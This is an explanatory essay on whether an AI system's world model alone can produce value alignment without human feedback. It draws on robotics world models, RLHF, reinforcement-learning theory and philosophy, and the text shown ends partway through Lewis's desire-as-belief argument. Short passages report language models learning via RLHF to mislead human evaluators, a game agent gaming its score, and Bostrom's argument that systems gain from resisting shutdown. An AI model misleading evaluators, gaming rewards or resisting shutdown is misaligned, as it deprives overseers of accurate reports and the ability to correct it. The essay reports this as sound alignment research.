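# Whether world modelling alone can provide value alignment without human feedback

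## What do world model, values and human feedback mean here?

A world model is an AI system's learned ability to predict what happens next, including the effects of its own actions. A system is value-aligned when it pursues what the people concerned value, including in situations its designers did not foresee. Developers of AI assistants currently work toward value alignment partly through human feedback, in which people judge samples of a system's behaviour and the developers train the system on those judgements. The question is whether a good enough world model could make this feedback unnecessary.

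The idea that world modelling alone could provide value alignment has some appeal. Many actions are bad because of their consequences, and a system that cannot predict those consequences has no way to avoid them. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner whose company AMI Labs develops world models, said in an April 2026 lecture that agents that act without being able to predict the outcome "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Foresight helps a system act well, but whether it is enough depends a good deal on what "world model", "values" and "human feedback" mean, and researchers use most of these terms loosely.

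### From prediction to action

Take a full cup of coffee near the edge of a table. The current state is the cup where it stands, a possible action is a ten-centimetre push toward the edge, and the next state is a cup on the floor. A world model makes predictions of this kind. In the notation of Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, leaving out one term discussed below, it is a function

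$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state now, $a_t$ the action, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ the predicted next state and $\theta$ the numbers that training adjusts. Because the action is one of the inputs, the same model can compare pushing the cup with leaving it alone. And because the output is again a state, a system can feed it back in and look several steps ahead, though errors pile up as it does so.

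Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a numerical score) often count a reward predictor as part of the world model. Under that definition the question is nearly trivial, because the model would contain a goal that somebody had supplied as the reward to predict. The interesting claim is about a model that predicts only states, so "world model" has that narrower meaning from here on.

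A world model predicts states but cannot act by itself. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system from Meta whose clearly separate parts make it easy to see what else an agent needs. An encoder turns camera images into long lists of numbers. The world model makes its predictions in the space of these lists, called the latent space, instead of in pixels. The largest version has 8 billion parameters and learned from 23 public datasets of robots handling objects, with 6,692 hours of video matched to the robots' actions.

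A cost function scores states, with lower scores being better. A reward function does the same with the sign reversed, so higher scores are better. RoboJEPA's cost function needs a photograph of the finished task, such as a block in the gripper. The encoder turns the photograph into a point $z_g$ in the latent space, and the cost of a plan is the distance $\lVert \hat{z}_{t+H} - z_g \rVert_1$ between that point and the state the world model predicts after $H$ steps.

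The last part is the planner, which searches for actions whose predicted results score well. RoboJEPA's planner samples many action sequences, uses the world model to predict the result of each, keeps the best-scoring ones and samples new sequences close to them. After the robot acts, it observes the new scene and plans again. On a real robot arm, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere.

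In this design, the goal enters in only one place. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a similar planner in which the goal image enters through the cost, while the encoder and the world model stay fixed throughout the experiments. Other agents use a reward that comes with the task. *H-JEPA* (2026) lists several, including Dreamer and MuZero, and contrasts them with models like RoboJEPA, which have no reward predictor.

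Some agents skip the search and instead use a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training builds the goal into that rule. An AI assistant is a policy in this sense, where the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next piece of text. The best-known form of human feedback trains policies.

### How people's judgements train a system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to get a reward function that nobody knows how to write down. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. The procedure has three steps.

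First, people compare pairs of outputs that the system has produced for the same prompt. Second, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a neural network that gives each output a score $r$, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula for tying scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

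The left side is the probability that a person prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ given the prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one is two points higher, its chance is about 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match what people chose. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with those scores replacing people's judgments from then on.

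The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) counts the steps slightly differently. The first step is teaching a language model to follow instructions, and the second includes both the comparisons and the reward model. Lambert also writes that RLHF made ChatGPT possible but is now one of several training stages, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

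The simplest reason to drop human feedback is cost. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. But cost can't be the only consideration, since Lambert also says that companies regard their human data as a competitive advantage and keep paying for it.

A more serious complaint is that human judges make errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by an AI agent. Committees of three, working without AI help, were right 62.5% of the time, slightly less often than an AI model on its own (65.3%). That figure is weak evidence about human judgement in general, because the researchers picked tasks on which both people and models make mistakes.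 The results on questions that the model got wrong are stronger evidence. Unaided committees were right on 36.7% of them, and committees who saw a list of candidate answers from the model were right on only 20.6%. Giving judges an AI assistant may therefore make them worse at correcting the model's errors, which oversight requires, although the two conditions were not a controlled experiment.

Training can also push a system toward errors that people don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They rewarded answers using a model fitted to human evaluations, and programs using a couple of easy tests that mimicked how people check code. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. Evaluators' error rate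 rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on the questions and from 31.3% to 45.7% on the programs. The evaluators had only three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and the models are old, so the exact numbers should not carry over to other settings. But when people reward work that looks right, training probably still favors work that looks right, even if it is wrong.

The third complaint is that people cannot judge some behaviour at all. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may act faster than anyone can review, or work outside the reviewer's expertise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) doubts that better-trained judges and clearer interfaces would fix this. But both papers also discuss ways to strengthen human judgement, such as splitting a task into pieces that a person can check. One can accept all these complaints and conclude that human feedback needs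 improving.

### Feedback is one kind of human input

Human feedback means people's judgements of a system's behaviour, such as ratings or comparisons, which developers use to train it. Human input means anything people contribute to a system's goals, which includes feedback as well as written objectives, goal images, instructions and data that people made.

People often set the standard for a system without judging its outputs themselves. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to compare outputs. Similarly, somebody has to decide what a program that checks mathematical answers should accept. Before each kind of task, RoboJEPA's developers moved the arm through a set motion, placed the object in position by hand and took the goal photograph.

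Human feedback comes after the behaviour, so a person can object to something nobody anticipated. A principle or a goal image is set beforehand and has to cover such cases already. Without feedback, there must be another way to correct behaviour that nobody foresaw.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and describes a turn toward "alignment without humans" in some of them. Those papers treat people as unreliable, expensive or slow, and replace them with AI judges or simulated people. They mostly propose doing without human feedback. Doing without human input is a far stronger idea and needs its own argument.

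### Three readings of the question

How strong a claim is it, then, that world modelling alone could provide value alignment? There are at least three versions.

On the no-input reading, prediction alone produces aligned goals, without anyone supplying a goal. After its first training stage, Meta's V-JEPA 2 is an example of a system with no supplied goal. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hid parts of videos and trained a model to predict the latent representation of what was missing, using more than a million hours of internet footage. The resulting model is good at recognising movements and anticipating what a person in a kitchen will do next, but it has no actions, cost function or planner. People filmed and selected the videos, so human input to the model is considerable, but nobody gave it a goal. Assran and colleagues make no claims about values, so a defender of the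 no-input reading would still have to explain how more training of this sort would lead to goals that people share.

On the more modest written-goal reading, designers state the objectives, the system uses the world model to plan how to reach them, and nobody judges the behaviour. RoboJEPA works this way with one photograph as its objective. LeCun has proposed an architecture that would do the same with a set of built-in cost functions and guardrails, which are fixed cost functions or constraints that rule out harmful plans.

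These two readings are easy to confuse. In their second stage, Assran and colleagues added under 62 hours of robot video and had robot arms pick up and place objects in two laboratories, "without any task-specific training or reward". That description is accurate and sounds like the no-input reading, but people still set the arms' goals by giving them images to plan toward.

On the human-data reading, a model that learns to predict human text or behaviour also learns human values, and developers can use those values without collecting feedback. The obvious candidate is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, which one can regard as a world model whose world is writing. A strong version of the claim, which Smart and colleagues quote from a 2024 paper by Pang and colleagues, is that language models can achieve value alignment "by themselves". A weaker version is only that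 the model contains the values and developers can access them. In both versions, people contribute an enormous amount of writing but never evaluate the system.

Evidence for one reading of these terms may not apply to another. A robot that reaches its goal image does not show whether goals arise from prediction, and a language model that answers moral questions well has had human help that a video predictor lacks.

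### What would count as success?

Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the papers they reviewed neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates the normative problem of which values a system should follow from the technical problem of how to get it to follow them. World modelling is mainly a proposal for solving the technical problem. It can be assessed without first settling whose values should take priority, by asking whether what the people concerned actually value guides what the system does.

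A high score on a set of tasks does not establish that. RoboJEPA's 67% measures how often the arm managed a grasp that somebody had specified, and even a perfect score would only show that it could carry out a goal it was given. Wen and colleagues recall a 2016 case in which a boat trained to play a video game circled in place, hitting the same target repeatedly because that earned points. The boat did well by the measure it was trained on, but its designers had wanted something else.

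Value alignment therefore has to hold in situations outside the tests, which are hard to sample. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to be flexible across uses, so no one can list every sequence of actions, or every failure, before release. Suppose a child's hand lies between the gripper and the cup, and no hand appears in the goal image or the test suite. A world model might accurately predict what the arm will do to the hand, but the system achieves value alignment only if that prediction changes the plan.

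## Does a world model contain a goal?

A world model in the narrow sense predicts states but does not score them. If it predicts that a robot's gripper will crush a child's hand, the prediction changes the robot's plan only if something else scores that outcome as bad. The main argument against expecting a good enough model to favour good outcomes, or at least to rule out some goals, is that the same predictions are equally useful for pursuing opposite goals.

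### The same predictions, opposite plans

A robot in a corridor can go Left or Right. Left leads to room A with probability 0.9 and to room B with probability 0.1, and Right has the reverse probabilities. Those four probabilities are the entire world model. If A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the expected reward is 0.9 for Left and 0.1 for Right, so the planner picks Left. If A's reward is −1 instead, the expected rewards become −0.9 and −0.1, and the planner picks Right. It now uses the same predictions to make reaching A less likely.

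Better predictions do not help choose between the two rewards. If the model had the two actions mixed up, correcting it would make the robot better at reaching room A under the first reward and better at avoiding it under the second. If somebody had fallen in room A and needed help, a robot with the first reward would go to them and a robot with the second would stay away, even though both had the same model of the building.

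The argument also works over many steps. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, start from a count of expected visits:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s',a') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s',\, a_t = a' \mid s, a, \pi)$$

The agent starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and then follows the policy $\pi$. For each later time $t$, the formula takes the probability that the agent is in state $s'$ and takes action $a'$, and adds these probabilities up. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. If $r(s',a')$ is the reward for each state and action, the total reward that the agent can expect, which researchers call $Q$, is

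$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M^\pi(s,a,s',a')\, r(s',a')$$

or $Q = Mr$ for short. This is just expected visits times reward.

For example, suppose the robot stays in whichever room it enters, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The discounted time in that room is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. After Left, the expected visits are 8.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and after Right they are reversed. A reward of 1 for A alone gives Left 8.1 and Right 0.9. Making B worth 3 as well doesn't require studying the building again, because the expected visits stay the same. Left now gets 10.8 and Right gets 25.2, so the robot should go right.

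*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula separates how the environment works from the reward. $M$ depends on the policy, so finding the best behaviour for a new reward means comparing policies. But the one-step predictions determine $M$ for every policy, so the comparison needs no further facts about the world.

Any reward can go with the same $M$, so $M$ alone does not determine which one is correct. This still allows for a rule that computes a goal from the model, as active inference attempts, and for a model of people that includes facts about what they want. But turning those facts into a score requires an additional step beyond prediction.

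### Learning first, goals later

If predictions and goals are separate in this way, an agent should be able to learn about its environment first and receive a goal afterwards. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this works and calculated how much exploration it requires. In their setting, an agent first explores an environment without rewards and records what happens. It then receives a reward function, possibly one that an adversary designed, and has to compute a good policy from its records alone.

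Let the environment have $S$ states and $A$ actions, and let each episode last $H$ steps. Jin and colleagues give an algorithm that, with probability at least $1-p$, finds policies within $\epsilon$ of the best possible score. The number of exploration episodes it needs is at most

$$\frac{c\, S^2 A H^5 \iota}{\epsilon^2}\,\big(1 + \epsilon\, S^2 H^2 \iota^2\big), \qquad \iota = \log\frac{SAH}{p\,\epsilon}$$

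where $c$ is a constant. The number of reward functions does not appear in the bound. The guarantee covers arbitrarily many of them, even if somebody chooses each one after seeing the policies for the earlier ones. The same records are enough for one goal, for a thousand goals, or for a goal and its opposite.

The algorithm explores by using temporary goals. For each state and time step, it defines a reward for being in that state at that time and learns policies for earning it. It runs all these policies to collect data, estimates the transition probabilities and passes them to an ordinary planner. The goals are spread over the whole environment, and the algorithm discards them at the end.

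Jin and colleagues also prove that any such method needs on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, while an agent that knows its reward from the start can manage with about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$. In an environment with a thousand states, preparing for every goal therefore takes roughly a thousand times as much experience as preparing for one. The difference arises because an agent with a known goal can ignore whatever is irrelevant to it.

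The theorem covers only environments with a finite list of states, which are much simpler than the environment of a robot with a camera. It also ignores states that are almost impossible to reach. In one example, even the best policy reaches one state only once in a million tries, and the algorithm may skip it. Skipping it loses little expected reward because all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If one outcome could be a million times worse than the rest, skipping it would be a serious mistake, so the guarantee for "every reward function" does not quite cover rare catastrophes.

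*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) notes that an agent with a reward-free world model still has to do heavy planning whenever somebody specifies a new reward. Zero-shot reinforcement learning is meant to do this work in advance, so that the agent can act on a new reward immediately. Touati and Ollivier's method for this, the forward-backward representation, directly applies $Q = Mr$.

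The method learns two functions, $F$ and $B$, whose outputs are lists of $d$ numbers. $F$ describes where the agent is likely to go from a state, and $B$ describes how the agent can get to a state. Training adjusts them until the product $F^\top B$ matches the expected visits $M$ (relative to how often each state and action appear in the training data). There is a whole family of policies, each with its own label $z$, which is also a list of $d$ numbers. The policy $\pi_z$ always takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. When a reward finally arrives, the system computes

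$$z_r = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\big]$$

as an average over the training data and runs the policy with that label.

With perfect training, that policy is the best one for the reward. Since $M = F^\top B$, the expected total reward $Mr$ equals $F^\top z_r$. The policy picks the action that maximises $F^\top z_r$, so switching to another action can never improve it, and in this setting a policy with that property is optimal. All of the learning happens before anyone specifies the goal, which is only $d$ numbers (about 100 were enough for navigation in Touati and Ollivier's experiments). To make the agent reach one state and avoid another, a user can set the goal to $B$ of the first state minus a multiple of $B$ of the second.

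In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) got a version of this to work on a real Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints. They trained one policy in simulation, then gave it several kinds of goal without retraining it. A goal could be a pose to reach, a motion to copy, or a reward function, for example one for a certain walking speed or wrist height. When they added two rewards together, the robot combined the behaviours and walked backward with its arms raised. Rewards were the least reliable kind of goal. In simulation, the version for the real robot scored about 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealised version with full information and fixed physics, but only about 2% lower on copying motions.

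The robot also did things that its current goal did not specify. After a strong shove, it took several quick steps before slowing down, and after somebody pulled it to the ground, it stood up and went back to its pose. The training objective suggests that the preferences behind this behaviour came from people rather than emerging from learning about the world. Besides the forward-backward term, the objective includes a reward for moving like the people in a set of 40 motion recordings, and penalties for undesirable behaviour such as pushing a joint to its limit. Li and colleagues attribute the graceful recoveries mostly to the training algorithm together with these additional terms.

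### Goals that do not fit

In practice, these systems do not work for every reward. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method treats a reward as zero if it is uncorrelated with $B$. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions, which means infinitely many in a continuous world. With fewer dimensions, the errors in $Q$ are always arbitrarily large for some rewards. The paper's simpler variant of the method raised zero-shot performance by 24% on average, but it does not remove this limit.

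Some of the loss is easy to recover once the reward is known. Sikchi and colleagues let pretrained agents practise on the task for a few tens of episodes, searching only for a better label $z$, and performance rose by 10–40%. So the agents had already learned better policies than those the formula for $z_r$ picked out. One reason, according to the paper, is that the formula can lose crucial parts of what the reward specified.

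Suppose $B$ encodes the position of the cup but nothing about the child's hand. A reward for sparing the hand then adds nothing to $z_r$, so it has no effect on what the robot does. Flipping the sign of a reward flips the sign of $z_r$, so a reward for harming the hand would add nothing either. The representation therefore limits which goals the robot can take on, but it does not determine whether the robot pursues a goal or its opposite.

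*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method, successor features, in which the agent predicts how much of certain features it will encounter, and a reward is a weighted sum of those features. One trivial way to represent any single reward is to make it the only feature, with a weight of 1. Such a system would be built around one goal, but changing the weight to −1 would give it the opposite goal.

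### Where working agents get their goals

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model that Assran and colleagues built on top of their video model, is a good test because they used so little information about tasks to train it. The training clips, from a dataset called Droid, show a robot arm that people steered by remote control. The clips came with labels for the task and whether the attempt succeeded, but Assran and colleagues ignored the labels and kept the failed attempts. That makes sense because a predictor can learn as much about cups from a failed grasp as from a successful one. From these clips, the model learned to predict how each movement of the arm would change the encoded camera image.

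Nothing in this training favours a cup on a shelf over a cup on the floor. The preference comes in with the planner, which uses the same kind of cost as RoboJEPA's, the distance between a predicted state and an encoded goal photograph:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{a}_{1:T};\, z_k, s_k, z_g) = \lVert P(\hat{a}_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $P$ is the world model, $z_k$ the encoded camera image, $s_k$ the current position of the gripper, and $\hat{a}_{1:T}$ a candidate sequence of $T$ actions. Only $z_g$, the photograph, specifies a goal. If the photograph showed the cup on the floor, the same model would produce a plan to put it there.

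For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, people had to supply part of the plan as well as the goal. They gave the planner three photographs instead of one, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Assran and colleagues explain that such tasks are hard to plan without intermediate goals because errors build up over long predictions, the number of possible action sequences grows very quickly, and the arm cannot simply move toward whatever looks most like the final picture.

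The success rates are averages across two laboratories, each of which ran ten attempts at each task. The arm always reached an empty position. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and it moved to a target position while holding either one in 75%. With three photographs, it picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 65%. Oddly, the full task succeeded more often than grasping alone. The extra photographs may have helped, but with so few attempts the difference could also be chance.

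Assran and colleagues regard the need for goal images as a limitation and suggest that language would be more natural. That would make it easier to give the robot a goal, but people would still be giving it. (Whether distance in the latent space is a good measure of what somebody meant by a photograph is a separate problem.)

Dreamer 4 also gets its goals late, but in a different way. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it practise in the game. In the first phase, it only learned to predict video. Most of this learning did not require records of the players' keyboard and mouse actions. With actions for only 100 of the hours, the model came most of the way to the accuracy it reached with actions for all 2,541.

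Hafner and colleagues introduced goals in the second phase. They defined 20 tasks using events logged in the recordings, added an input that tells the agent its current task, and attached two small networks, one to predict rewards and one to choose actions. In the third phase, the agent practised inside its own predictions and learned to get more of the predicted reward. During testing, it followed a fixed list of tasks leading to a diamond, which takes a human player about 20 minutes to get. It obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and a diamond in 0.7%, making it the first agent to get a diamond after learning only from recordings.

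In this design, the part of the network that receives the task can use information from the world model, but no information flows back, so only actions directly influence the predicted future. The task is withheld from the world model because recordings in which the player's task is to find a diamond tend to end with one. A model that received the task might learn to predict a diamond regardless of what the agent does, and practising inside such predictions would teach the agent very little.

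The separation is not perfect, since the second phase trains the shared network on rewards as well as video, which may affect its predictions. Still, it is significant that the developers wanted the separation. To be useful for planning, a world model should make predictions that do not depend on what anybody wants to happen.

### From a capable agent back to its model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if its developers never built one in. The theorem does not show the converse, that any system with a world model must also have agency and goals.

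The agents in the theorem are policies that receive a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between sequences, such as repairing a broken machine or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success has to be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues give a procedure that asks the policy what it would do under various goals and calculates the transition probabilities from its answers. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

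$$\lvert \hat{P} - P \rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The procedure gives the agent goals that it can meet by achieving either of two incompatible sub-goals. A competent agent pursues the sub-goal it is more likely to achieve, so each choice reveals which is more probable. Suppose the robot in the corridor can walk back and try again, and $\delta$ is 0.1. If it can handle goals with 11 steps, its choices give the 0.9 probability of reaching A to within about 0.14. With 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.045.

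In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the procedure recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. Agents that optimise only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model. The main theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant. It shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

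Richens and colleagues describe model, goal and policy as a triangle in which any two help to determine the third. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a model and a policy, and their theorem recovers a model from a policy and a goal. None of the three starts from a model alone. Even a model and a policy together can leave the goal partly open, because fully determining a reward requires knowing the best policy in several environments. For example, a robot that always goes left, toward A instead of B, might value A at 1 and B at 0, or A at 100 and B at 50.

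The theorem fits the two-room argument. To count as general, an agent must be able to reach either A or B, whichever is its goal. Its world model lets it do both, so the model cannot be the source of a preference for one of them.

### Models built around a reward

The argument so far depends on the model predicting states. Some systems predict rewards instead, and their models do contain a goal. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, MuZero, which was trained to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games without being given the rules.

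MuZero updates an internal state for each imagined move, but training never compares this state with the actual board or screen. Training only checks predictions of the immediate reward, the total future reward, and the move that a search would choose, so the state can leave out details that don't affect the score. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning.

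*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory behind such models. It calls two models value equivalent if both give the same estimates of reward for a chosen set of policies and value functions (a value function assigns each state the reward the agent can expect from there on). If the set is small, many wrong models pass this test. Suppose the corridor example has another room, C, and both B and C are worth 0. Left fails to lead to A one time in ten, and a model that wrongly sends the robot to C in those cases still gets every expected reward right, so training on reward won't correct it. If C turns out to contain a staircase that the robot could fall down, the model will be wrong about how often Left exposes the robot to that danger.

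This can be remedied by testing the model against more policies and value functions. With $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions, the set of models that pass has at most $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk)$ dimensions, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This shrinks to zero, leaving only the true model, when the policies cover every action and there are as many independent value functions as states. A model that works for every goal must therefore describe the whole environment, which is consistent with the amount of data that Jin and colleagues found is needed to explore without a reward. Building a goal into the model saves capacity and data, so developers have a reason to do it when they can.

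*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how useful MuZero's model is beyond MuZero's own way of playing. The study trained 80 agents across three simple environments, which involved balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The model was accurate over a few steps for actions the agent was likely to take, and became less accurate as the actions became less likely. The study then removed the learned policy that normally steers the search and let the planner explore freely. This search worked with a perfect model, but with MuZero's model it partly worked for the pole and failed completely in the other two environments.

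One could still flip the sign of the rewards that MuZero predicts and have the planner look for a way to crash the spacecraft. Given these results, the planner would probably do this badly, because crashing on purpose is unlike anything in the agent's recent experience. In this sense, MuZero's model is less neutral than the corridor model. But it does not support the no-input reading, on which prediction alone produces aligned goals, because the goal in the model is the game's score, which somebody supplied.

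Models that predict only states are not completely neutral either, because people choose the data. Assran and colleagues set by hand how often each video source appeared in training. They also filtered their largest source, 1.4 million hours from YouTube, to resemble a handful of existing datasets of human activities. This improved accuracy by 1.4 points on average over unfiltered video. Their model predicts in a latent space, so it can also ignore details such as the position of each blade of grass, and a planner that uses it can pursue or avoid only what the encoding keeps.

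Half of the clips that Hafner and colleagues used to train Dreamer 4's agent showed a player completing one of the tasks. They did not train the world model on those clips during this phase, because a model trained mostly on successes may predict success for plans that would fail.

Training a world model only on careful, considerate behaviour would not give a planner good values. The model would probably predict the results of considerate plans better than those of cruel ones, which would make the planner less skilled at causing harm, but it would still pursue a harmful goal if given one. The gap in the data would also hurt a system with a good goal, because avoiding harm requires predicting it. If a robot's model was trained without examples of hands near a gripper, the robot may crush a hand even though its cost function strictly forbids it, because the model failed to predict the injury.

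## Does understanding human values lead a system to share them?

Suppose a robot's world model predicts that the gripper will crush a child's hand, and also that the child will scream, that the parents will be horrified and that nearly everyone would call it wrong. Such a model contains quite a lot of information about human values. If understanding values led a system to share them, a good enough world model would align the system without anyone having to supply a goal. Philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about the human version of this question, which is whether believing that something is good can motivate a person to act without a desire.

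### Hume on reason and desire

The classic case against the idea that understanding human values leads a system to share them comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which makes two points. The first is that writers on morality go from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be without explaining the step. From "the gripper will crush the hand" and "this will hurt", it does not follow that the robot ought to stop, unless one adds the premise that robots ought not to hurt people. A model of human values doesn't supply that premise, because "the parents think the robot ought to stop" is just another statement about how things are.

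Hume's other point is about motivation. He held that people can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what they want, but that only passions, which philosophers now usually call desires, make them want anything. He even accepted that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. This point is independent of the first, because somebody could agree that no "ought" follows from an "is" and still think that a person who comes to believe an "ought" will be motivated to act on it.

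According to Hume, a desire does not contain "any representative quality", whereas a belief is a kind of copy of the world. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, call the modern version of this idea "direction of fit". When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, but when a desire doesn't, the person tries to change the world. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gives the example of a man who shops with a list while a detective lists what he buys. If butter is on both lists but the man has bought margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, and the detective's is in the record.

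A world model is like the detective's record, since training corrects it when it doesn't match what happened. If the detective copied the man's shopping list, they would know exactly what he wanted, but they wouldn't want to buy his groceries. Sobel and Copp argue against using direction of fit to define belief and desire, so the example is better as an illustration than as a proof.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

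The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning one that a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. For example, an extremely capable system could have the final goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible.

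Bostrom also gave arguments that do not depend on Hume. He argued that even if some beliefs motivate people, it should be possible to build a system in which they have no such effect. He added that if full rationality includes caring about morality, a system might be excellent at achieving its goals without being fully rational.

People often confuse the thesis, which is about what is possible, with the claim that bad combinations are likely. The owner of a combination lock can set it to any number, but many choose a birthday. Similarly, the goals of AI systems depend on how developers build and train them, and some goals may be far more common than others. Bostrom separately argues that most goals are worrying because a system can usually better achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. But that doesn't establish which goals training will produce.

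If the orthogonality thesis is true, understanding human values doesn't guarantee sharing them. Systems that learn from human writing might still usually end up with decent goals, but only evidence about actual training can show whether they do.

### David Lewis's argument

Hume's opponents can point out that people sometimes act on a belief about what is good, against everything they seem to want. The philosopher David Lewis gives an example in *Desire as belief* (1999; first published 1988). Your department has to choose between two job candidates. Neiss is an old friend, affable and fair-minded, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You want Neiss as a colleague, but you reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good.

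Lewis, who sided with Hume, answered that you also have a desire to hire the best candidate. It is a "cold" desire, with no enthusiasm in it, but cold desires can move people too. This seems a little too convenient, since one can always suppose that there was another desire. Lewis also offered a proof, though, directed at a precise version of the opposing view that he called desire as belief:

$$V(A) = C(A^\circ)$$

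Here $A$ is a proposition, such as "Meane gets the job", and $A^\circ$ is the proposition that $A$ is good. $C$ is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, and $V$ measures how much the agent wants a proposition to be true. Both run from 0 to 1. According to the equation, a rational agent who is 50% confident that hiring Meane would be good wants it to degree 0.5.

Lewis showed that this conflicts with standard decision theory once the agent learns something. The simpler of his proofs, from 1996, needs two further assumptions. The first is that the agent updates in the usual Bayesian way, by ruling out whatever the evidence excludes and scaling up the remaining probabilities in proportion. The second, called Invariance, is that learning that $A$ is true does not change $V(A)$. The argument for Invariance is that $V(A)$ is already an estimate of how good things will be if $A$ is true.

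Suppose the agent now learns $A$. By desire as belief, the new value of $A$ has to equal the new credence in $A^\circ$, which is $C(A^\circ \mid A)$. By Invariance, the value has not changed, so it also equals the old credence. Therefore

$$C(A^\circ \mid A) = C(A^\circ)$$

and this has to hold whatever the agent has learned before. But it is easy to find evidence that breaks it. Say you start out with equal credence in four possibilities, and a reliable colleague then tells you that at least one of two things is true: Meane gets the job, or it would be good if Meane did.

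| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

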